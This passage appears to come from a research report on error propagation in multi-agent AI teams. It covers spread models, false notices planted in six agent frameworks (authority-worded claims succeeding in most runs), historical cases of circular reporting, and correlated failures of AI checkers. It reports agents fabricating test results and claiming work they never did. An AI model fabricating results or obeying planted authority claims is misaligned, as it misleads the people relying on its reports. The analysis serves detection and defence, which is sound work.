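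*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit on the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. Suppose each of n agents makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error spoils the result. The team's failure rate is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than n × p, so the team can fail at most n times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used teams of no more than four, so the 17.2 that *Biological Motifs* cites alongside its theorem can't be a ratio of this kind.

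Trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success on its own once Kim and colleagues controlled for other team features. This was a weak test, because they gave each structure a single amplification value for all tasks, so the effect of amplification can't be separated from the effects of the structure's other features. The success rates are better evidence that comparing outputs helps than the amplification factors are.

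### A model of how a claim spreads

An amplification factor says nothing about which agents take up an error, or when. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in much the same way that epidemiologists model an infection. They follow one false claim through a team in rounds, and count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. For each agent i, the model predicts the probability of adoption in the next round:

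sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t.
- aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, and 0 if it doesn't.
- β is the chance that reading the claim from one agent leads the reader to adopt it.
- δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, for example after checking a source.

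The first part of the sum covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that don't hold it yet. The product (∏) is the chance that none of an agent's sources persuades it, so 1 minus the product is the chance that at least one does. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads the claim from one convinced source has a 37% chance of adopting it. With three convinced sources, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. In the model, each repetition counts as a new chance to persuade, even when all three sources copied the claim from the same place.

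S(t), the average of sᵢ(t) over all agents, is the expected share of the team that holds the claim. Xie and colleagues define a false consensus as S(t) rising above a chosen threshold and staying there for several rounds.

They also derive a warning sign for the early stage, when few agents hold the claim. It should spread if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where A is the table of all the aᵢⱼ and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly the connections feed back into each other. For five agents who all read each other, ρ(A) is 4. For a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, it is 2. In a one-way chain nothing feeds back, so ρ(A) is 0 and the rule never predicts spread. Yet in Xie and colleagues' own test, 92% of the agents in a one-way chain ended up with the claim. An error in a chain doesn't need feedback, because it only has to survive a few hand-offs. The rule is therefore no use for a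 team like the one in the running example. Xie and colleagues describe it as a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk.

The full equation matched the observed spread closely, but this was an easy test because Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to only four data points for each topology. The "claim" was a random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if it repeated the codeword exactly, so the test measured copying and not belief. The fitted values are still informative. β was 0.92 in the chain and only 0.37 in the team where all agents read each other, but 98% of the agents in that team ended up with the codeword because each had so many chances to pick it up.

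### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted a more realistic error in teams built with six popular agent frameworks. They added a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved to the instructions of the first agent to receive work. Each team had three or four agents, including a reviewer or tester.

| Framework | Topology | Agents that adopted the notice by the end |
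|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangGraph | Hub and workers | 100% |
| CrewAI | Hub and workers | 100% |
| AutoGen | All read a shared conversation | 100% |
| CAMEL | All read a shared conversation | 100% |

The team's structure mainly affected how fast the notice spread. In the chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In the hub teams, it reached the workers as soon as the hub adopted it, and in the shared conversations it reached everyone within three messages. The reviewers didn't reliably stop it. This was close to a worst case, because they may have had no way to find out that the notice was outdated, and an agent has good reason to follow its own instructions.

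The results were very different in a second experiment, in which the false claim arrived in an ordinary message and Xie and colleagues checked whether it affected the final product. A plainly worded claim rarely did, although it succeeded in 46.7% of MetaGPT's runs on mathematics problems. The same kind of claim, reworded to sound like company policy or something an administrator had verified, succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the rate was 32% to 52%. False security warnings succeeded nearly as often.

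In this experiment, the wording made a larger difference than the topology. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a hub and workers, yet the policy version succeeded every time in LangGraph and no more than about half the time in CrewAI. The gap must come from how the two frameworks pass on or use messages, which a diagram of who reads whom doesn't show. The plain claims had a low success rate, but the runner's sentence may be accepted more often because, although it doesn't appeal to authority, it is the result the analyst is waiting for.

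Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at step 2, one round of work already contained the error, and by step 6, 3.9 rounds did. These counts measure how much work needs correcting, which is bound to grow, and don't show that agents resist a late correction. The defence Xie and colleagues propose traces the history of each claim and holds back unsupported ones, without changing how the agents are connected.

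### Where the error starts

Xie and colleagues found that, in the two hub frameworks, an error that began with the hub reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. One convinced agent is 25% of a team of four, so in many runs even the worker that received the error can't have adopted it, perhaps because the hub never gave it a turn. The comparison may exaggerate how well a hub filters its workers' errors, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

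The good result for hierarchies comes from the main experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which the faulty agent was always one that did the work, such as a debater or solver, and never the judge. When they rewrote the profile of an agent that gives instructions, the team solved fewer programming problems than when the faulty agent was a worker. The success rate was 25.3% instead of 29.3% in Camel and 22.0% instead of 26.8% in MetaGPT. These differences amount to only seven or eight problems, but both systems did worse. A hierarchy can contain a worker's fabrication if the orchestrator has something to compare it with, but it will quickly spread one that the orchestrator makes up.

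The starting point may also explain why one of the earliest studies of topology reached the opposite conclusion about chains. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the group that developed REPA) had six agents answer the same questions and revise their answers over ten rounds after reading their neighbours' reasoning. One agent was an attacker that argued for wrong answers. The version published in 2025 reports how often the other five, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, judged 153 factual statements correctly.

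| Topology | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| Fully connected | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| Ring | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| Tree | 93.9% | 75.0% |
| Star | 95.0% | 66.8% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that teams with fewer connections are safer, but the attacker's position also differed between networks. The paper reports how central the attacker was in each network, and the values match an attacker at one end of the chain, with one neighbour, and at the hub of the star, connected to all five other agents. The star's poor result is therefore partly due to the attacker being at the hub.

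The fully connected team supports this reading. Its attacker also reached all five colleagues directly, but accuracy fell only half as much as in the star. Each agent in the fully connected team heard from four honest colleagues as well as the attacker, while each agent in the star, judging by the same network measures, heard from only two. More connections therefore did not always make things worse. The damage seems to depend on how many honest answers an agent can compare with the false one.

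The agents in *NetSafe* could also answer the questions themselves, so its chain is very different from the runner's. On mathematics problems, where an agent can redo the calculation, all five topologies ended with accuracy between 83.0% and 85.8%. Yu and colleagues also averaged accuracy across all five honest agents, so an agent far from the attacker raised the score. Huang and colleagues scored only the team's final output, which an error anywhere in the chain can spoil.

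Results on team size conflict in a similar way. When Yu and colleagues enlarged the star from seven honest agents to nine, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.1%. *ResMAS* (2026) found that resilience increased with the number of agents and connections, but it studied random agent failures rather than an attacker arguing for wrong answers. Extra connections can help a team replace an agent that fails, but they also create more paths for a persuasive false claim to spread.

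### Newer models

Better models might make the topology less important. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because the studies measure different things.

Zhou and colleagues compared changing the team's structure with changing the model, using 1,408 faults that they had tested with every model and structure. Switching to the flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching to another model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. This makes sense for lost messages, since no model can use evidence it never receives. The same pattern probably holds for a fabricated test score.

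*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often teams carry out harmful requests. With Qwen3-VL, a hub with workers was the riskiest topology, completing 37% of harmful tasks, compared with 20% to 21% for the others. With Llama 70B, the riskiest was a team in which all the agents were connected to each other. With GPT-5.4, the rate was never above 3% for any topology. A ranking of topologies from one model may not hold for another. But GPT-5.4's resistance probably comes from training to refuse harmful requests, and that training would not apply to a fabricated accuracy figure that looks plausible.

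*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that better models write more persuasive explanations, so other agents are more likely to defer to them. In Anthropic's scout experiment, by contrast, newer models were harder to mislead, but they had overlapping reports to compare. When agents rely mainly on each other's explanations, a stronger model may make a wrong answer more convincing.

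## When one source is mistaken for several

In the model of Xie and colleagues, when three agents that already accept a false claim repeat it to another agent, that agent has three chances to adopt it, even if all three copied it from the same place. People make this mistake too. Intelligence officers use the term "circular reporting" for cases where several sources seem to confirm a claim but all got it from one source. Sometimes whoever first made the claim hears it back and takes it for outside confirmation.

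Circular reporting persuades people because independent agreement is usually good evidence. If two people look into something separately and give the same answer, they probably didn't both make it up. This reasoning fails when the second person only read what the first one wrote. Readers often can't tell when this has happened, because people who repeat a claim reword it, leave out where they got it, or name a more respectable source than the one they used.

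### What double counting does to the odds

Suppose the analyst in the running example starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the new method is better, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report that the method is better should change those odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

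If a source is four times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, the report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. A second report then arrives that, on its own, would also multiply the odds by 4.

| Where the two reports come from | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources | 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4 | 80% |
| One source, which the second report copies | 1/4 × 4 × 1 = 1 | 50% |

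The second factor drops to 1 because the analyst must calculate it given that the first report already exists. An agent that copies whatever it reads would have produced the second report whether the claim was true or false, so that report adds no evidence. The error grows with every copy the analyst counts as independent. Counting three gives 94% and counting five gives 99.6%, when the right answer is still 50%.

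A repeated claim can still be evidence, depending on how well the person repeating it checked it. If a colleague passes on every true claim but catches half of the false ones, the colleague's report has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 67%.

If the result was fabricated, even 50% is too high. The runner never ran the test, so it would probably have reported a good score whether or not the method was better. The likelihood ratio of its report is therefore close to 1, and the analyst should stay near 20%. The analyst can't know that the result was fabricated, but it could at least avoid counting the same report twice.

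### The Niger uranium documents

In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush said the British government had learned that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. The claim was part of the American case for invading Iraq. Much of the American intelligence behind it came from forged documents about a uranium sale by Niger.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the CIA reported on 15 October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A second report, on 5 February 2002, included what was supposed to be the verbatim text of the agreement. Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency found the second report more impressive because it had more detail, but it was not a second source, because both reports relied on the same foreign intelligence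 service, widely reported to be Italy's.

Other information also looked like confirmation. Reporting from 1999 had mentioned that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican planned a trip to Niger, and the new reports mentioned the trip too. That match is weak evidence of a sale, because a forger could also have known about the trip.

In November 2002, a French foreign ministry official told American diplomats that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. This seemed to add a second government's opinion, but on 4 March 2003 the US government learned that the French had based their initial assessment on the same documents. This is a clear case of circular reporting, although French officials later gave a different account. According to the Los Angeles Times article *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence*, they had seen no support for the claim, and one called the statement attributed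 to the British "totally crazy". Perhaps different parts of the French government held different views.

The CIA also sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in February 2002. The information he brought back was separate, but it concerned a different claim. A former prime minister told him he knew of no uranium contract with Iraq, but recalled an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations". The former prime minister took this to mean uranium and let the matter drop. Most American analysts thought Wilson's information made the reported sale more credible, while the State Department's intelligence bureau thought it supported its own doubts. When US officials gave the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a year later, they included notes citing the foreign reports and Wilson's trip together as evidence of an attempted purchase.

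The British source is the hardest to judge. Britain had published its claim in September 2002. In October, the CIA told the White House that the evidence was weak and that it disagreed with the British about it, and the White House dropped the claim from a speech. By January, speechwriters were looking for a source they could name in public, and the CIA official they consulted preferred the British paper because it was unclassified. Officials on both sides later said they hadn't discussed whether the claim was credible. The address therefore named Britain to avoid citing classified material, but a listener could easily have taken this as confirmation from a second government.

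Secrecy also made it hard to find out whether the two governments relied on the same source. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public investigation of the war, records a minister's answer that the assessment used information from another government's intelligence service. Britain could not pass the information on without that service's consent.

The British evidence may have been separate from the forgeries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*, American and British investigations in 2004 both found that the two governments may have had a stronger case than most people believed. The forgery undermines the report of a sale, but it doesn't prove that Iraq never tried to buy uranium. The CIA was more sceptical, concluding in June 2003 that without the forged documents, the other reporting was not enough to show that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

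Someone could have exposed the forgery much sooner. One of the documents referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. An Italian journalist gave copies to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, and an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau became suspicious almost at once. The CIA's analysts didn't ask for copies until January, because they believed they had already seen the verbatim text. The IAEA received the documents on 4 February 2003 and rejected them within a month.

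On 7 March, the agency's director told the UN Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic" (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). The CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, and in April it recalled its three original reports. The recall came about 17 and a half months after the first report and almost six months after the documents reached the embassy.

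The analysts did not ask because they had a quotation from the evidence and treated it as the evidence itself. An agent that finds test output pasted into a colleague's message may likewise see no reason to open the log.

### How citations turned a hypothesis into a fact

Scientists publish their sources, so tracing a scientific claim should be easier than it was for the CIA to trace one. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces the claim that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with the disease inclusion body myositis. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected every English-language paper in PubMed that addressed the claim and found 242 papers with 675 citations.

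Only a few of these papers tested patients' muscles for the protein and related molecules. Four that reported finding them became leading authorities in the network. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Six other papers weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer.

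The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this original data, and the six critical ones received 6%. Authors left out the critical results rather than arguing against them. So did the laboratory behind the four supportive papers, which had also produced two of the critical ones. In one of those two, it reported that immune cells in the muscle also produced β amyloid, and in other inflammatory muscle diseases too. The laboratory's authors cited other papers with original data on the protein 104 times but never cited that one.

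Greenberg distinguishes several ways in which citations can distort a claim:

| Distortion | What authors do |
|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers whose results conflict with the claim |
| Amplification | Support the claim by citing papers that contain no data on it |
| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change what it means |
| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it as one |
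| Dead end citation | Cite a paper that contains nothing about the claim |
| Back door invention | Present short conference abstracts as full, reviewed papers |
| Title invention | Put a result in a paper's title that the paper doesn't report |

In one case of transmutation, a paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. The claim appeared in 27 papers with 37 supporting citations, nine of which were to papers that did not address it. In a case of diversion, a paper found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three papers cited it as confirmation.

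Amplification made a small amount of data look like a lot. Greenberg counted citation paths, meaning chains in which each paper cites the next. By 2007 there were 220,553 paths supporting the claim and 28 criticising it. Paths multiply quickly, so a large count can rest on little data. If ten papers each cite all the earlier ones, 511 paths lead back to the first, even if only the first has any data. In the real network, 95% of all paths ran through just four review papers by a single research group. Someone who read ten recent articles might have thought that ten teams had weighed the evidence, when many of them had relied on the same few summaries.

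Authors can also hide their dependence on a summary. Judging by its title, *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* concerns authors who learn about a study from an intermediary but cite only the original. Anyone who later counts the citations will think these authors read the study themselves. If the intermediary misreported the study, they will all seem to have independently misread it in the same way.

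Greenberg tested whether citation bias was enough to produce the one-sided result. He simulated a version of the network in which every statement supporting the claim also acknowledged the critical papers available at the time, and five of the six critical papers became authorities too. He also obtained nine successful grant proposals that addressed the claim, and found citation bias or some form of invention in eight.

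The study shows that agreement in the literature made the evidence for the claim look much stronger than it was, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Greenberg did no experiments, and people can disagree about whether a citation distorts a source, though a second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers. The critical results had been in print for about 12 years when Greenberg collected the papers, but someone had to go through them all and separate those with data from those without to see how one-sided the citations were.

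### Citogenesis on Wikipedia

In the first two cases, the claim mostly spread outwards from its source. On Wikipedia it can come back. Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, coined the word "citogenesis" for this in 2011. It works like this:

1. Someone adds a claim to a Wikipedia article without a source.
2. A journalist in a hurry copies the claim and doesn't mention Wikipedia.
3. A Wikipedia editor looks for a source, finds the journalist's article and adds it as a reference.
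4. Other writers see a claim with a reference and repeat it, which gives editors more sources to cite.

Each person after the first may be acting in good faith. The editor in step 3, who turns a copy into a source, is doing what Wikipedia asks of its editors.

A well-known example is the "Brazilian aardvark", a name that an American student made up as a joke. In July 2008, he added it to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, as another name for the animal. Newspapers and books began to use the name, and one of the newspaper articles became a reference for it on Wikipedia. The joke lasted almost six years, until *The New Yorker* told the story in 2014.

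Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so a suspicious reader could have found the edit that introduced the name and seen that the newspaper article came later. Comparing dates reveals citogenesis because a real source has to be older than the claim it supports. "Brazilian aardvark" eventually becomes one of the coati's names if enough people use it, but repeating the runner's fabricated measurement of 84.2% can't make it a test result.

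### An invented disease

AI systems have already spread at least one invented claim that later appeared in a scientific paper. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints (studies that have not been peer-reviewed) about it. A reader would have counted four sources, but all of them came from the same team.

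As clues that the work was fake, the team gave the lead author a name that translates as "lying loser", thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements, and stated in at least one of the papers that it was made up. Even so, by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't mention bixonimania.

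Scientists then cited the preprints. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 real patients with dark circles around their eyes (*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*). They found that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 for those with mild ones. While discussing screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light, and said research on the mechanism was under way.

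This gave the invented disease a much better source. Anyone who looked it up could now find a hospital study that named it in the same paragraph as a discussion of screens and eye strain. The study had not tested for bixonimania and cited only the invented research for the name, but a search tool that returned just the relevant passage might not have shown that.

The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to "a fictitious disease", and records that the authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server has also taken down the two original reports.

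The case shows that several AI systems will repeat an invented claim from a handful of web pages, including some with obvious signs of a hoax, such as thanks to the Starship Enterprise. People invented the disease and planted it on purpose, much as researchers plant errors in fault-injection experiments. The chatbots repeated it, and so did the scientists, but the notice gives no sign that the scientists learned of it from a chatbot. There is also no evidence that any chatbot's answer went back onto the web and became a source for the next one, so the record doesn't support calling this machine citogenesis.

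### The loop inside a team of agents

In a full loop, an agent invents a result and saves it, and that agent or another later retrieves it as outside evidence. Each of these steps already happens separately. Transluce's study of coding sessions found that agents reported work they had not done, and Martin and colleagues describe a team of 1,000 agents that logged its finished work in a shared database. The full sequence that follows is hypothetical.

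The runner saves its 84.2% to the shared database. The writer saves the final report to the project folder, and the report calls the new method "clearly better". Another agent reads the report and adds a line about the new method to a summary page for other teams. A month later, a planner on one of those teams is deciding whether to test the method before adopting it. It searches and finds the database entry, the report and the summary page.

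These look like three different kinds of source, each worded differently. If the planner started out 20% sure of the improvement and multiplied its odds by 4 for each source, it would now be 94% sure. It might then write that "three internal sources confirm the improvement", skip the test and save its own conclusion, which the next search would find as a fourth source.

The runner itself could be misled by its own database entry. When a developer restarts it with an empty context window, nothing there shows that it wrote the entry. A person who had made up a claim might remember doing so when they read it in a newspaper, but the agent would receive the entry as a search result. In Bronder's experiments, Claude Opus 5 nearly always used a wrong record when the user had told it in advance to inspect the records.

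How far the claim can spread depends on where the agents save it. If it stays in the project's database, the team can find the entry and delete it, though copies may survive in other files. Once an agent publishes the claim on a public web page, other companies' agents can retrieve it, and developers may include the page in the training data for a new model. That model might repeat the claim without citing a source. If someone used the model to check the original page, its agreement would look like background knowledge, even though the model learned the claim from that page.

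Counting sources can't protect a team from this, and neither can requiring two of them. The planner in this example has three, and all three depend on the runner's sentence. For each source, the planner has to check whether the author ran the test or read about it.

### Where the human cases are a poor guide

The human cases most resemble this loop in how the origin of a claim gets lost. The CIA's analysts had a quotation instead of the documents, and many authors in Greenberg's study relied on reviews that contained no data. In both cases, people then counted repetition as support. Evidence against a claim also spread less readily than the claim itself. In November 2002, the US Navy reported that uranium bound for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin. An American officer looked inside in December and saw what appeared to be bales of cotton, but his findings didn't come out until February, after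 the State of the Union address. Agents may well have the same problem. If an agent looks for the test output and finds nothing, it has no result to save, so the database keeps the 84.2% and no record of the failed search.

Some of the causes don't apply to agents. Greenberg suggests that researchers have an incentive to join the prevailing view because it helps them publish and win grants. Agents don't need grants, but they could end up with the same pattern just by trusting what their search returns, so a fix that changes people's incentives might not help with agents.

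A large team of agents can also write, read and cite a claim many times in an hour, whereas the coati kept its false name for almost six years and the β amyloid claim built up its citations over more than a decade. Outsiders therefore have much less time to notice a false claim, and the number of copies is an even worse guide to how much anyone has checked.

Human readers usually differ from one another more than agents do. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the Niger reports from the beginning, partly because it thought Niger was unwilling and unable to make such a sale. One of its analysts was suspicious of the documents as soon as he saw them. If a team's agents all run on one model, there may be no agent that would object. Such agents can also make the same mistake without sharing a source, so tracing claims to separate origins doesn't guarantee that the errors are independent.

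In one respect, though, teams of agents are much easier to investigate. Greenberg had to search 766 papers for relevant statements, and the British government couldn't show its evidence to others without permission. A company that keeps complete traces can search them for the first appearance of "84.2" and see whether a test program produced it. This takes seconds if the later claim still contains the number or a record of which earlier claim it came from. It works only inside the company's own systems, since a web page doesn't come with the trace of the agent that wrote it. Someone also needs a reason to search, and the false claim that the coati was an aardvark stayed on Wikipedia even though anyone could read the edit history.

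## Why separate checkers often miss the same error

The team in the running example has one reviewer, which approved a paragraph based on a test that never took place. A developer could add reviewers by running the same one three times, asking three different models, or taking a majority vote among five agents. These agents judge the claim separately, without discussing it as they would in a debate. They can still agree on a wrong verdict without having read each other's output, unlike the sources in circular reporting, which agree because they all copied one source. Researchers call agents' errors correlated when the agents err on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent.

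### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for adding voters is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two verdicts. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, so knowing that one voter got a case wrong says nothing about whether the next one did. Then

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

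C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. If p is above one half, adding voters raises the majority's accuracy toward 100%. With p = 0.8, three voters reach 89.6% and nine reach 98.0%. The majority gets worse as voters join if p is below one half, which could easily happen when a fabrication looks plausible enough to fool most reviewers.

### Three checkers that each miss one fabrication in five

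Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of fabricated results, and the team rejects a result if any of them objects. A fabrication then gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time.

Now suppose that 15% of fabrications fool every checker, and that the checkers miss the rest independently. Each checker still misses 20% overall, so its miss rate m on the remaining 85% has to satisfy

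0.15 + 0.85 × m = 0.20, which gives m ≈ 0.059

P(all three miss) = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.15

About 15% of fabrications now get through, nearly 19 times as many as before. A developer who tests the checkers one at a time would measure a 20% miss rate in both cases and couldn't tell them apart. Adding more checkers wouldn't help much. Ten independent ones would all miss a fabrication once in ten million times, but in the second case 15% would still get through.

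*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general version of this model, in which a hidden "shared failure" occurs with some probability and changes every worker's error rate. The example above is the extreme case, where a shared failure makes every checker wrong.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025; not the group that measured error amplification) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

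| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

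Random guessing is a weak baseline, because writers of multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error, since they would all be marked wrong for the same correct answer. The measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the chance that three reviewers all miss a fabrication. It is more useful for a team that has two agents answer separately and accepts the answer if they agree.

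*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that the more accurate models were, the more alike their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The study compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Accurate models often agree even when they are unrelated, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions. The study's measure, CAPA, therefore corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. It compares the observed agreement, based on the probability each model gives to every answer option, with the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy.

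Goel and colleagues also tested models as reviewers. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key, and each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

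This correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the leniency. One simple explanation, though, is that a judge tends to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. If a developer builds the runner and the reviewer on the same model, the reviewer will probably be lenient in exactly the cases where the runner is likely to err.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli converted their correlation into a number of independent votes:

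effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (identical errors). On the main set of 1,000 items, φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

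All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. They all gave the same label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9%) were wrong, so unanimous approval is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Some of these errors are debatable. The "right" label was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, so the models may sometimes have shared a defensible reading. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when it chose the better of two responses, a task it did much more accurately.

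The best single judge did about as well as the panel on the main set and better on two others. The comparison favors the single judge, because Kohli identified it after seeing the scores, and a developer would have to choose in advance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. The models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer often lost the vote.

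### What re-running a model adds

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested 28 models on tasks closer to a reviewer's job. The models had to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to math problems, programs and answers to questions, many of which contained known errors. Li and Hai assume that a model gives each item a hidden score and accepts the item if the score passes a cutoff. They then estimate how strongly two models' hidden scores correlate.

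Across several runs of the same model with some randomness, the median correlation between runs was 1.00, and a majority vote among three runs hardly improved on a single run. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation between models on faulty items was about 0.6. The table applies these figures to three checkers that each miss 20% of fabrications.

| Assumption | All three miss | At least two miss |
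|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.8% | 10% |
| Different families, hidden scores correlated at 0.6 | 6% | 17% |
| 15% of fabrications fool every checker | 15% | 16% |
| One model run three times, correlation 1.00 | 20% | 20% |

Mixing model families is therefore worth doing. It cuts the share of fabrications that get past all three checkers from 20% to about 6%, though independence would have cut it to 0.8%. Most of the gain disappears if the team accepts whatever the majority accepts. Li and Hai also derive the error rate of a majority vote with an unlimited number of voters:

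lowest majority error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, p is the accuracy of one voter and ρ is the correlation between hidden scores. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the result is about 14%.

Rejecting a result whenever one checker objects also blocks sound results. If three independent checkers each wrongly reject 10% of sound results, this rule rejects 27% of them. The right threshold depends on whether accepting a bad result or rejecting a sound one does more harm. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the threshold on that basis accounted for 82% of the improvement over simple majority voting, and allowing for correlated errors accounted for the rest.

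Some developers still calculate reliability as if errors were independent. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, describe a product design from the company Lyzr in which up to 13 agents vote on each small step. They report that agents with a 5% error rate reach 3.4 errors per million steps this way. But they also report a correlation of about 0.08 between model families, and their own formula for correlated errors then allows an error rate of up to

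0.92 × (error rate if independent) + 0.08 × 5% ≈ 0.4%

That is 4,000 per million. Patel and colleagues say the design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but that figure comes from an algebra mistake. Solving the formula correctly for 13 agents gives a limit of about 0.00005. The formula is an upper bound, so the true rate could be lower, but the formula can't guarantee 3.4 per million. They do acknowledge that voting can't correct an error all the agents share.

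### Programs written separately

Engineers ran into this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The method's reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program.

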